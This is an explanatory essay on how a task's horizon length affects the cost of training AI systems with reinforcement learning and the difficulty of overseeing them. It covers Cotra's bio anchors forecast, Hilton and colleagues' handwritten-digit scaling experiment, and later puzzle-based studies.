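# Task horizon length as a shared driver of training cost and oversight difficulty

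## What a task's horizon is, and why it might raise both costs

The horizon of a task is the number of dependent decisions or actions it needs from start to finish. Correcting a typo takes one or two. Running a software project for a month takes thousands, and many depend on earlier ones. For example, the database the team picks in the first week limits what it can build in the fourth. The project is also slower to practise and harder to judge. Someone learning to fix typos can make a hundred attempts in an afternoon and see at a glance whether each one worked. Someone learning to run month-long projects gets twelve attempts a year, and an outsider who wants to know how a project is going must either wait for the end or understand it well enough to judge the decisions as the team makes them.

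Developers now train AI systems on long tasks that are more like completing a project than fixing a typo. Training on these tasks is expensive, and people find it hard to supervise, evaluate and debug the systems doing them. If task length causes both problems, shortening the horizon should ease both. But if the problems have different causes, developers could learn to train on long tasks cheaply while people remain unable to check the results.

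### What "long" can mean

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents (systems in which a language model takes many actions in pursuit of a goal), treats the horizon as a property of the task rather than of the system attempting it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's "intrinsic horizon" as the smallest number of effective actions with which an ideal agent could finish it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones online within a price limit takes eight actions, starting with searching, filtering by price and sorting by rating, and ending with the checkout. The intrinsic horizon is still eight even if an agent takes fifty actions. The number of actions logged in an agent's run therefore reflects both the length of the task and the agent's mistakes. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang,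 Wen and colleagues, 2026), repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty.

Researchers also measure length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods, gives typical figures for several kinds of task. A turn here is one response by the model. In the longer tasks, each response includes an action, and the result of that action follows.

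| Kind of task | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 |
| Simulated household and shopping errands | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 |
| Repairing faults in real software | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 or more |

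The number of decisions in a task isn't proportional to the number of tokens it uses. A competition problem can use as many tokens as a shopping errand but involve several times as many decisions, and a software repair can use ten times as many tokens as a competition problem but involve about the same number of decisions.

Machine running time is also distinct, since a program that takes an hour to compile adds an hour to an attempt but no decisions. In *KLong* (2026), a method for training agents on very long tasks, one attempt at a task can last more than 12 hours.

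A task's horizon can also mean the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this measure to define a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. Human time is convenient to use but a doubtful measure of difficulty. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks in what sense Amundsen's feat was three-fifths as hard.

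Of these lengths, feedback delay may matter most for training cost and oversight difficulty. It is the time, or the number of steps, between an action and the first reliable sign of whether it was good. Feedback delay often grows with the horizon, but it doesn't have to. A long calculation has a long horizon but almost no delay if a teacher checks every line. Planting an orchard can come down to one decision about which variety of tree to plant, but the grower won't know for years whether it was a good choice.

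A long horizon is a property of the task, whereas long context and long-term memory, which people often confuse with it, are properties of the system. Long context is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory keeps information from one step or session available in later ones. Chen and colleagues show that the three can vary independently. An agent with a short context can work through a long task if the surrounding software keeps summarising what has happened. A model with a very long context still has no long-term memory if every session starts without information from earlier ones.

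### How a model learns from attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. One complete attempt is called a rollout, or episode. Outcome supervision scores only the final result, such as whether the answer is right or the software passes its tests, while process supervision scores the individual steps regardless of the final result.

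Outcome supervision leaves open which of many actions caused the success or failure. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, manages without an answer. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the average of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(\tau_j)$$

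Here $\tau_i$ is attempt $i$, $R$ is its score (say 1 for success and 0 for failure) and $G$ is the number of attempts. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's number. As Zhang observes, a wrong action at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. If all eight attempts fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

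Zhang roughly estimates that with 100 turns and a pass/fail score, the useful signal per action, relative to the noise, is about a hundred times weaker than with one turn. But Zhang writes elsewhere in the survey that no general multiplier follows from the horizon alone, since the noise also depends on how the actions relate to one another and on the baseline that the method subtracts.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) separately calculates how little information a model can get from a pass/fail score. The score carries at most one bit, and carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens at most a hundredth of that. In pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token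 of a vast body of text, each token offers something like 3 bits. The essay quotes the writer Steve Newman, who calls it "a slow way to make progress" when each attempt is a month-long project and the model gets a single bit a month.

These are upper limits, and the essay qualifies them. Partial credit can raise the amount of information in a score, and a bit about whether the work succeeded may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a hasty web comment. Reinforcement learning has also produced large gains in mathematics and programming despite these limits. The calculation therefore gives a reason to expect training on long tasks to be expensive, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the cost.

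### Small errors over many steps

Length also affects how often there is a success to learn from. Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that a model gets each one right with probability $p$, that its errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the attempt. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 99% of the time at each step. Such a model completes 90.4% of 10-step tasks and 36.6% of 100-step tasks. The same calculation gives about 0.7% for 500-step tasks.

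Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length at which success falls to some chosen rate $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing a task falls to one half at 69 steps. With 99.9%, it falls to one half at 693 steps, so an improvement that would barely show up on a test of single steps makes the manageable task ten times as long.

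The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much training a task requires. A trainer who scores only outcomes needs on average $1/p^n$ attempts to see one success. At 99% reliability, that is fewer than three attempts for the 100-step task and about 152 for the 500-step task. Each attempt at the longer task is also five times as long, so if every attempt runs to the end, one success takes about 280 times as many actions. At 99.9% reliability, it takes only about 7.5 times as many. The effect of length depends heavily on how good the model already is at the individual steps, so it can shrink as models improve even though the tasks stay the same.

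This is a baseline. Real runs do better than the curve when agents repair their mistakes, and worse when one mistake makes the next more likely.

### The argument for a common cause

Put together, these pieces suggest why one property might raise both costs:

1. The more dependent actions a task needs, the longer the wait for a reliable sign that any one of them was good.
2. The sign is thin when it comes, often a single pass or fail for the whole attempt.
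3. The trainer therefore needs more attempts to find out which actions to encourage, and each attempt takes longer.
4. The overseer, meaning the person or model that judges the system's work, has to approve actions before their consequences are visible. An evaluator comparing two systems gets one result from each long run. A debugger starts with a failure at the end and perhaps hundreds of actions that could have caused it.

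The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that more actions mean a longer wait for feedback. If something reliable checks the work along the way, a task can have a very long horizon without much feedback delay, and then neither training nor oversight suffers much. On this reading, more decisions make training and oversight harder only by delaying feedback.

The argument also omits a difference between training and oversight. A trainer can buy more attempts and let the luck average out. An overseer watching one run in a real company cannot, but can read the plan, the messages and the output of every tool, which a pass/fail score leaves out. Training cost grows with the number of attempts multiplied by their length, while oversight cost grows with the amount of reading and the skill it takes. The two need not grow at the same rate.

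Evidence from deployed systems gives the human side of the claim some support. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. These figures are consistent with people losing track of long runs, but also with agents making too many mistakes to be left alone.

The broadest evidence for a common pattern comes from Chen and colleagues, who sorted 1,547 papers from 2024 to 2026 by topic. They find that signals based only on outcomes become uninformative as the horizon grows, both in training and in evaluation. Researchers in both areas have responded by deriving denser signals from the individual steps. In training, they estimate which part of an attempt deserves credit for the outcome or build a second model to score each step, while evaluators now examine the whole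 record of a run instead of counting passes.

This is suggestive, but some of the evidence behind it has little to do with length. One of the survey's main examples is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software and tests check the repairs. An audit found that in 32.67% of the successful repairs the solution already appeared in the fault report or its comments, and that another 31.08% passed only because the tests were too weak. Excluding both kinds cut one leading system's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. A pass can therefore be poor evidence that an agent is able to repair the fault, but a leaked answer would make a pass on a one-minute task just as unreliable.

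Chen and colleagues also worry about the remedy, because if trainers and evaluators share the same wrong ideas about what good partial progress looks like, the evaluation will tend to miss the faults that training introduced. They offer this as a hypothesis and found no experiment that tests it.

### What would count as a test

A proper test would change only the length of a task, then measure how much it costs to train a system on it and how hard the work is to oversee. An increase in both with task length would support the claim, while an increase in only one would count against it.

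It is hard to change a task's length without changing anything else. Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthen tasks either by inserting steps that no agent can skip, such as one or two extra permission checks in an operating-system task, or by joining several independent tasks into one. Inserted steps tend to add sub-goals and branches, which make the task harder to plan as well as longer. Joining tasks lengthens the horizon but may not lengthen the feedback delay, because an overseer can often check the pieces separately.

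Sinha and colleagues come closer to changing length alone. They give a model a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn the model receives a word and must add its number to a running total, so every step is of the same kind and there is nothing to plan. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost perfect on the first step, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning helped greatly, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. So length alone can make a trivial task hard to do, but this task remains easy to check because a few lines of code produce the correct total after any number of turns. The experiment did not measure training cost. If that cost rose with the number of turns, the task would be evidence against a shared driver, because training would become more expensive while oversight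 stayed easy.

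## The forecast that multiplied training compute by horizon length, and the experiment that tested it

The best-known attempt to quantify how a long horizon affects training compute is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The report estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning roughly a system that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Cotra assumed that training compute rises in direct proportion to the horizon, so if useful feedback takes a thousand times as much experience to arrive, training takes a thousand times as much computation. Three years later, researchers at OpenAI tested this assumption on a small scale and found that it was only partly right.

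### The formula

Cotra estimated how much computation transformative AI would need and how quickly the amount a developer could afford would grow, then looked for the year in which the two would meet. She counted computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Since nobody knew how many FLOP such a system would need, she took several guesses from biology. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists six of these "anchors". One is the computation that brains performed over the whole of evolution, another is what a single human brain performs on its way to adulthood, and another starts from the size of the human genome. The remaining three assume a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a human brain, and they differ only in the horizon. For these, the formula is

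$$\text{Training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

- $F$ is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would get through in a second. For a language model it is about three or four words of text, as CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains.
- $H$ is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds.
- $P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
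- $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of effective horizons the model has to go through in training. With her values of $K = 1700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of the effective horizon, $H$. It measures how much data it takes, on average, to tell with a chosen degree of confidence whether a small change to the model was an improvement. That depends on how long the consequences of an action take to play out, but also on how rare and noisy the scores are, how much luck is involved, and whether some important situations rarely come up. So the effective horizon is closer to feedback delay than to the number of decisions in a task, but broader than either.

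Cotra works through an example in which a model learns to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. A person typically needs several hours of play to get good at a new game, and she takes the effective horizon to be one hour, so $H$ is 3,600 seconds. She assumes a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with three billion parameters and $10^{11}$ operations per subjective second. It needs

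$$1700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{10}$$

effective horizons, or about 65 billion hours of play. The total is

$$10^{11} \times 3600 \times 6.5 \times 10^{10} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

which she rounds to $2 \times 10^{25}$. (Her written-out calculation has $10^{11}$ in place of the parameter count, but the total fits three billion.) At $10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, that comes to about $200 million. Because $H$ multiplies everything else, a horizon of one second would bring the cost down to about $65,000, and a horizon of one year would raise it to about $2 trillion.

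For transformative AI, she assumed about $10^{16}$ operations per subjective second and $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, both with wide uncertainty. She divided the possible horizons into three ranges. The last column gives the weights that CeSIA reports.

| Range | Effective horizon | Middle value | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ FLOP | 15% |
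| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | $10^{38}$ FLOP | 20% |

The medians come from probability distributions, so multiplying the middle values together doesn't reproduce them. The long-horizon median is ten million times the short-horizon one.

### Why the horizon might be long or short

Cotra called the horizon her "biggest source of uncertainty", and thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible.

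Her case for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learned compared with people. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years. She expected a transformative system to need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and guessed that developers would have to train for that ability directly. Natural selection also favored animals that learned well, but each comparison between two animals took roughly a generation, which was months or years for the relevant species. If training has the same delay, each comparison between two versions of a model could require months or years of experience.

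But a long-term skill may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. She imagines a simulated body that earns a reward only after it has moved left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is complicated, but the feedback on it is quick. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps per lesson, but there is very little to learn. If the model needs $N$ examples of moving and $M$ examples of choosing a direction, the average horizon is

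$$\frac{N \times 1 + M \times 10^4}{N + M}$$

With a million examples of moving and a hundred of choosing a direction, that comes to about two steps. She thought something like this had happened with OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a team battle game. Games last about 20 minutes, but the system beat strong human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because it was very good at fast combat.

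The average depends heavily on the mix. In one of her models, a fraction $q$ of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next timescale up, and so on to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if $q$ is 0.8 and 4.4 years if $q$ is 0.2.

A trainer can also shorten the horizon by having an overseer immediately reward actions that are likely to help later, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth long before the benefit arrives. But the overseer has to know which early actions are good, and Cotra did not estimate how hard that would be. On tasks where nobody can tell, trainers can't use this method to make training cheaper. Difficult oversight would then be one reason training is expensive, rather than a separate effect of the same long horizon.

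### Why noise grows with the number of actions

The usual theoretical reason for a multiplier is that sharing one score among many actions makes the score a noisy guide to each of them. The simplest case is a policy gradient, the basic form of reinforcement learning that GRPO and many other methods build on. For action number $t$, the adjustment to the model is

$$g_t = s_t\,(R - b)$$

Here $s_t$ is the change to the parameters that would make that action more likely, $R$ is the total reward for the attempt and $b$ is the average total reward. Suppose an attempt has $h$ actions, each of which earns its own reward, $r_1$ to $r_h$, but the procedure uses only the sum. Suppose also that the rewards are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$.

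1. The total splits into the reward that action $t$ earned and everything else: $R = r_t + \sum_{u \neq t} r_u$.
2. Everything else has nothing to do with action $t$. It pushes the adjustment up in some attempts and down in others, and over many attempts these pushes cancel out.
3. In a single attempt they don't cancel. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the other $h - 1$ rewards contribute a variance of $(h-1)\sigma^2$.
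4. The variance of the adjustment is therefore about $A + B(h-1)$. $A$ is the noise that would remain if the procedure used $r_t$ alone, and $B$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$.
5. Averaging $n$ independent estimates divides the variance by $n$. To keep the noise at the same level as $h$ grows, the trainer needs a number of samples proportional to $A + B(h-1)$.

For example, suppose that each of 101 actions has an equal chance of earning one point or none. A good choice at one action adds at most one point to the total. Luck in the other 100 typically moves the total by about five points in either direction, so it takes many samples to detect the effect of the one choice.

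Each sample here is a single action, so each attempt supplies $h$ samples. If every action is practice at the same skill, the number of complete attempts needed levels off as $h$ grows, and the cost rises because each attempt is longer. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, an essay on the lack of research into this question, gives the example of a model that plays 1,000 games of tic-tac-toe in a row and then learns only its total score. The essay suggests that learning from this score wouldn't be much harder than learning from the result of one game. By the calculation above, the model would need about as many total scores as single-game results, but it would have to play 1,000 games to get each score.

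### The experiment with handwritten digits

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) set out to measure how the compute needed for reinforcement learning depends on model size, the amount of practice and horizon length.

They first needed a measure of progress, because game scores don't rise smoothly with training. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a model earns a point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of a level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little additional skill. So they replaced the score with a measure called intrinsic performance, the least training compute needed to reach that score across models of all sizes in the same family. If that minimum is $10^{16}$ FLOP for an average of 20, every model that averages 20 has an intrinsic performance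 of $10^{16}$, however much compute its own training used.

With this measure, the learning curves followed a regular pattern:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \left(\frac{a}{N}\right)^{\mu} + \left(\frac{b}{E}\right)^{\nu}$$

$I$ is intrinsic performance, $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the number of interactions (single steps of practice). The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The first term on the right is the shortfall from too small a model, and the second is the shortfall from too little practice. Researchers had already found a law of nearly the same form for language models.

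They tested the law in three settings. The first was Procgen, a set of simple video games with program-generated levels. They used easy and hard versions of three of the games, with 200 million interactions per run. The second was a one-against-one version of Dota 2, on which they trained for between 13.6 billion and 82.6 billion interactions. The third was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which they trained for about 34 million interactions. The law fitted in all three settings once they left out the early part of training.

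It implies that the best model size for a given compute budget grows as a power of the budget. The exponent was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for the Procgen games, around 0.76 for Dota 2 and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digits, compared with about 0.50 in the most careful measurement for language. Hilton and colleagues didn't trust the exact exponents, since they had not tuned a separate training run for each budget. But the differences in the amount of training needed were too large for this to explain. To be efficient, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. They suspected a longer horizon was part of the reason, and used the digits to test this.

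At each step of the digits task, the model sees a random digit, names it, and gets 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The next digit has nothing to do with the answer. The task therefore has a horizon of one decision and no feedback delay. To lengthen the horizon artificially, Hilton and colleagues changed the training algorithm so that it credited each answer with the rewards for later digits as well:

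$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \text{with} \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}$$

When $h$ is 1, $\gamma$ is zero and each answer gets only its own reward. When $h$ is 256, $\gamma$ is about 0.992, so the reward for the next digit counts almost as much as the answer's own, and the reward for a digit 100 steps later counts nearly half as much. The experiment used ten values of $h$ from 1 to 256.

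The later rewards are pure noise, for the same reason as in the derivation above. Their variance is

$$(\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots)\,\sigma^2 = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)\sigma^2$$

This is zero when $h$ is 1 and grows linearly when $h$ is large. Hilton and colleagues therefore predicted that the number of interactions a model needs would be the sum of a fixed part, intrinsic to the task, and a part proportional to the horizon.

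The results came close to the prediction. For each model size, the number of interactions needed to get 99% of the digits right lay near a straight line when plotted against the horizon length $h$, and the line started well above zero. The numbers ranged from roughly one million to six million, so making the horizon 256 times as long raised the number needed by a factor of about six at most. The fit was worse for larger models and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number needed fell as $h$ rose, which the researchers attributed to imperfect settings in the training procedure.

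A made-up example shows how much the fixed part matters. Suppose a task needs $1000 + h$ samples. The last column shows how many it would need, from the same starting point, if the number of samples were strictly proportional to $h$.

| Horizon $h$ | Samples needed, $1000 + h$ | Samples needed if proportional to $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000,000 |

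Raising the horizon from 1 to 1,000 doubles the training needed instead of multiplying it by 1,000. Doubling the horizon comes close to doubling the training needed only when $h$ is much larger than the fixed part. Cotra's multiplier is therefore right for long enough horizons, but someone who measures the training needed for a short task and multiplies it by the horizon will overestimate what a long task needs. The size of the error depends on the size of the fixed part, and Hilton and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the fixed part is negligible for any realistic task.

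Another result supports the form of her formula. A longer horizon mostly multiplied the compute needed by some factor, while the exponent relating compute budget to best model size stayed similar. The exponent drifted down at long horizons, but that measurement is unreliable because the larger models were undertrained there. If the exponent is in fact stable, it is reasonable to estimate the effects of horizon and model size on compute separately, as she did.

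The digits experiment made training artificially difficult. The reward for each answer was available immediately, but the algorithm blurred it with the rewards for other answers. Training then took several times as much compute, although a person could still check any answer at a glance. A trainer who wanted a model to read digits would set $h$ to 1 and avoid the extra compute, so the experiment is weak evidence that training can get harder without oversight getting harder too. It does support the idea that training gets harder when feedback on an action is mixed with the effects of other actions, even if the number of decisions in the task stays the same.

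### What the digits leave out

Cotra's effective horizon includes rare rewards and other sources of noise, but Hilton and colleagues tested only the span over which the algorithm assigns credit. They acknowledge that they left out reward sparsity, where a model seldom receives any reward. In the digits task, a reward is available at every step, and even a model that guesses at random receives it about one time in ten.

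Sparse rewards can require far more training than linear scaling with horizon length suggests. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* describes a standard toy problem in which an agent has to move $n$ steps along a line before it gets any reward. If it chooses between forwards and backwards at random and has to go forwards 20 times in a row, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Each further step doubles the expected number of attempts. This is the same exponential growth as in the $1/p^n$ formula for tasks where one error ruins the attempt, and careful averaging doesn't help until the first success. The problem almost disappears if the agent can study a recording of an expert, because there is so little to learn.

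Given the digits experiment, long tasks could need either less or more training compute than the forecast assumed. The fixed part lowers the estimate, while sparse rewards could raise it by much more. The steps in the digits task are independent, whereas in most long tasks an early action changes which choices are available later. Hilton and colleagues speculate that in such tasks the horizon that matters is the delay between a reward and the actions the model is currently learning. They also speculate that this delay may grow during training, as the model masters the skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback. Researchers have since run closer tests on language models, using puzzles that differ only in length.

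### Whether anyone can use the multiplier

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, also from Epoch AI, examines the general claim behind the forecast. The claim is that the computation needed to learn a task is the task's horizon multiplied by the model's size raised to a power that is the same for every task. The horizon is the length of the feedback loops in learning. These loops last less than a second for balancing a pole on one's hand and months or years for running a company, so running a company could have a horizon up to a hundred million times as long.

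The author tentatively concludes that the hypothesis can't provide useful estimates for transformative AI even if it is true. One way to measure a task's horizon is to train many models on the task and infer the horizon from the results, but such experiments are easy to get wrong. Published estimates of how data needs grow with model size differ widely, and the author thinks many are wrong even though world-class teams produced them. The alternative is to reason about how long the feedback loops must be. This will tend to overstate the training compute needed, because someone learning to run a company also learns from quicker feedback, such as how a meeting went or whether a customer replied. Nobody knows how to divide the skill into parts with short and long loops, or how much each part matters.

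The other obstacle is that developers can avoid much of the compute that long horizons would require. In pretraining, a language model gets feedback on every token, so the horizon is about as short as it can be. The skills it learns transfer to longer tasks, which may then need only a little training with slow feedback. Similarly, a curriculum lets the model do most of its learning on short or easy versions of a task before training on long ones. The hypothesis might still hold within each phase of training. One could then estimate the compute for each phase and add up the results, though the author had not tried this.

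In the discussion below the article, the author still thinks it more likely than not that the number of feedback loops a model needs grows in proportion to its size, and considers Cotra's broad ranges a reasonable way to handle horizon length. The author also suggests leaning towards the short end, because researchers have so often turned long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones. This is a fair reading of the record on training compute, but it doesn't settle whether oversight also becomes easier. Pretraining on text reduces the compute needed to train a model to run a company, but it gives the board no new way to find out whether this year's decisions were good.

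### The forecast from 2026

The forecast put transformative AI at around 2050. A 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, calls this date no longer plausible and traces most of the error to underestimated algorithmic progress rather than the horizon. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the later estimate was 200%. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently it is used, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

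According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the horizon assumptions hardly mattered in the end. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and an estimate that uses only the medium horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same result. That is true of the average, but the horizon matters more to anyone who has to choose between the ranges. A rough calculation makes this visible. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020. If effective compute grows at a constant rate from there, it reaches Cotra's three medians in these years:

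| Horizon | Median requirement | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | $10^{31}$ FLOP | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium | $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | $10^{38}$ FLOP | 2047 | 2035 |

Her own model did not use a constant rate, so these are not her dates. A mistake about the horizon shifts the date less when growth is faster. Choosing the wrong end of the range shifts it by 13 years at the slower rate and by about seven at the faster one.

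The long end of the range went with the prediction that skill at long tasks would lag far behind skill at short ones, while a rival view held that it would follow quickly. If every tenfold increase in the horizon takes ten times as much training compute, models should match people at short tasks early and at long tasks much later. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* explains that this would have been reassuring, because a system that seemed as capable as a person over a few minutes would fail over months, and its skill at short tasks would give people plenty of warning. The paper also expresses doubt that things would work out so neatly, partly because long tasks offer more chances to recover from mistakes. For example, a manager who often misjudges job candidates can still build a good team by replacing the people who don't work out. Another reason for doubt is that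 the Dota 2 system, despite its short training horizon, learned to take heavy losses fighting a monster for an item that would help it perhaps 20 or 30 minutes later.

The forecast correctly predicted that models would become good at short tasks first, but it got the gap between short and long tasks wrong. The length of the tasks models can complete has grown steadily since. AI Futures Project, drawing on METR's measurements, puts the doubling time at between three and seven months, or 3.3-fold to 16-fold growth a year. Growth in effective compute falls within that range, so the trend doesn't refute the idea that training compute must be proportional to task length. Long tasks may really need that much more compute, and developers' budgets may have grown fast enough to pay for it. Alternatively, the multiplier may have been too high, since developers began to train models specifically to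 act as agents from about 2024. The comparison is loose because METR measures human working time, which is a different quantity from the effective horizon.

AI Futures Project expects the same proportional increase in task length to require less additional training as tasks get longer. People manage long projects by dividing them into stages, tracking their progress and learning what they need along the way. A model that can do this for a year-long project may need few new skills for a century-long one. On this view, going from one second to one day takes more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although both are increases of roughly 100,000 times. The argument is based on how people seem to work, not on data from training models, but if it is right, a fixed multiplier is wrong.

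Forecasters have changed how they use task length in their models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two successors that kept Cotra's method of calculating the compute requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Other forecasts treat the length of the tasks a model can do as a result of its training, whereas Cotra's $H$ was a factor in the compute required. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, starts from the equation $Y = F(AC)$, in which $Y$ is METR's time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers than to time horizon, partly because it is clearer what level of speed-up would count as full automation of coding.

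Recent experience with software suggests that a single multiplier for length also ignores how hard the work is to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicts that at the end of 2026, models will succeed half the time on fairly difficult software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks need few new ideas and are easy to check. For a 90% success rate, it predicts task lengths closer to hours or days. These easy-to-check tasks would be among the longest that models can do at all, and a program can test the work as it progresses.

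## Training language models on puzzles that differ only in length

Testing the effect of length alone requires making a task longer without making it harder in any other way. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* by building sets of tasks that need the same rules and kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. They then trained language models on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

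One of the tasks was Sudoku, where the player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit once. The number of empty cells sets the number of actions. Emptier grids usually need cleverer deductions too, so the comparison is fair only if the long puzzles can be solved with the same techniques as the short ones. The researchers also used Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle where the player moves vehicles to let one car out, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent searches for a product matching a description. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short summary of the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers checked their findings on a model with 4 billion parameters and on two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

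### Training that collapses

In the experiment with handwritten digits, a longer horizon meant that the model needed more practice. Kim and colleagues found a worse effect on longer puzzles, where the success rate rose for a while and then suddenly collapsed. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), another summary, reports that training remained stable on the two shortest levels of puzzle but collapsed on the next two, which had 20 to 30 empty cells. Labindex reports that artificially lengthening the horizon during training also eventually led to collapse. This is good evidence that length was the cause, rather than some unnoticed difference between the puzzles.

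Other researchers have seen the same thing with agents that use tools. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) cites three studies from 2025 in which reinforcement learning became less stable as the interactions grew longer. A horizon multiplier like Cotra's can't describe this, because it assumes that enough practice will always produce the result, and more of the same practice doesn't help once training has collapsed.

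Longer puzzles made training much harder, but their solutions stayed easy to check. A program can check a finished Sudoku grid by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes, which takes no longer if 45 cells were empty at the start than if 10 were. A person can do it in a few minutes. This is evidence against the idea that length always makes both training and checking harder, but it is weak evidence, because the researchers chose tasks that a program could score and did not ask anyone to supervise the models. They also chose to delay the feedback, since a program that knows the solution could mark each digit as the model writes it.

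### Why longer puzzles are harder to learn from

Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to exploration and credit assignment. Exploration here means coming across a successful attempt in the first place. Under the $p^n$ formula, a model that gets 99% of its steps right completes only about 0.7% of 500-step tasks. Suppose the trainer uses GRPO and has the model attempt one such task 16 times. The chance that all 16 attempts fail is

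$$0.993^{16} \approx 0.89$$

so the batch contains a success only about one time in ten. In the other nine cases the model learns nothing. A trainer who wanted a 90% chance of seeing at least one success would need about 330 attempts at the same task. On a 100-step task, the same model succeeds 36.6% of the time, and the chance that 16 attempts all fail is less than one in a thousand. The model is equally good at each step in both cases, but on the shorter task nearly every batch is useful and on the longer one nearly every batch is wasted.

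Credit assignment is a problem even when some attempts succeed, because the correct actions in a failed attempt get the same penalty as the wrong one. With only one success in 16 attempts, these penalties cancel poorly, and training makes a correct move less likely if it appeared only in failed attempts.

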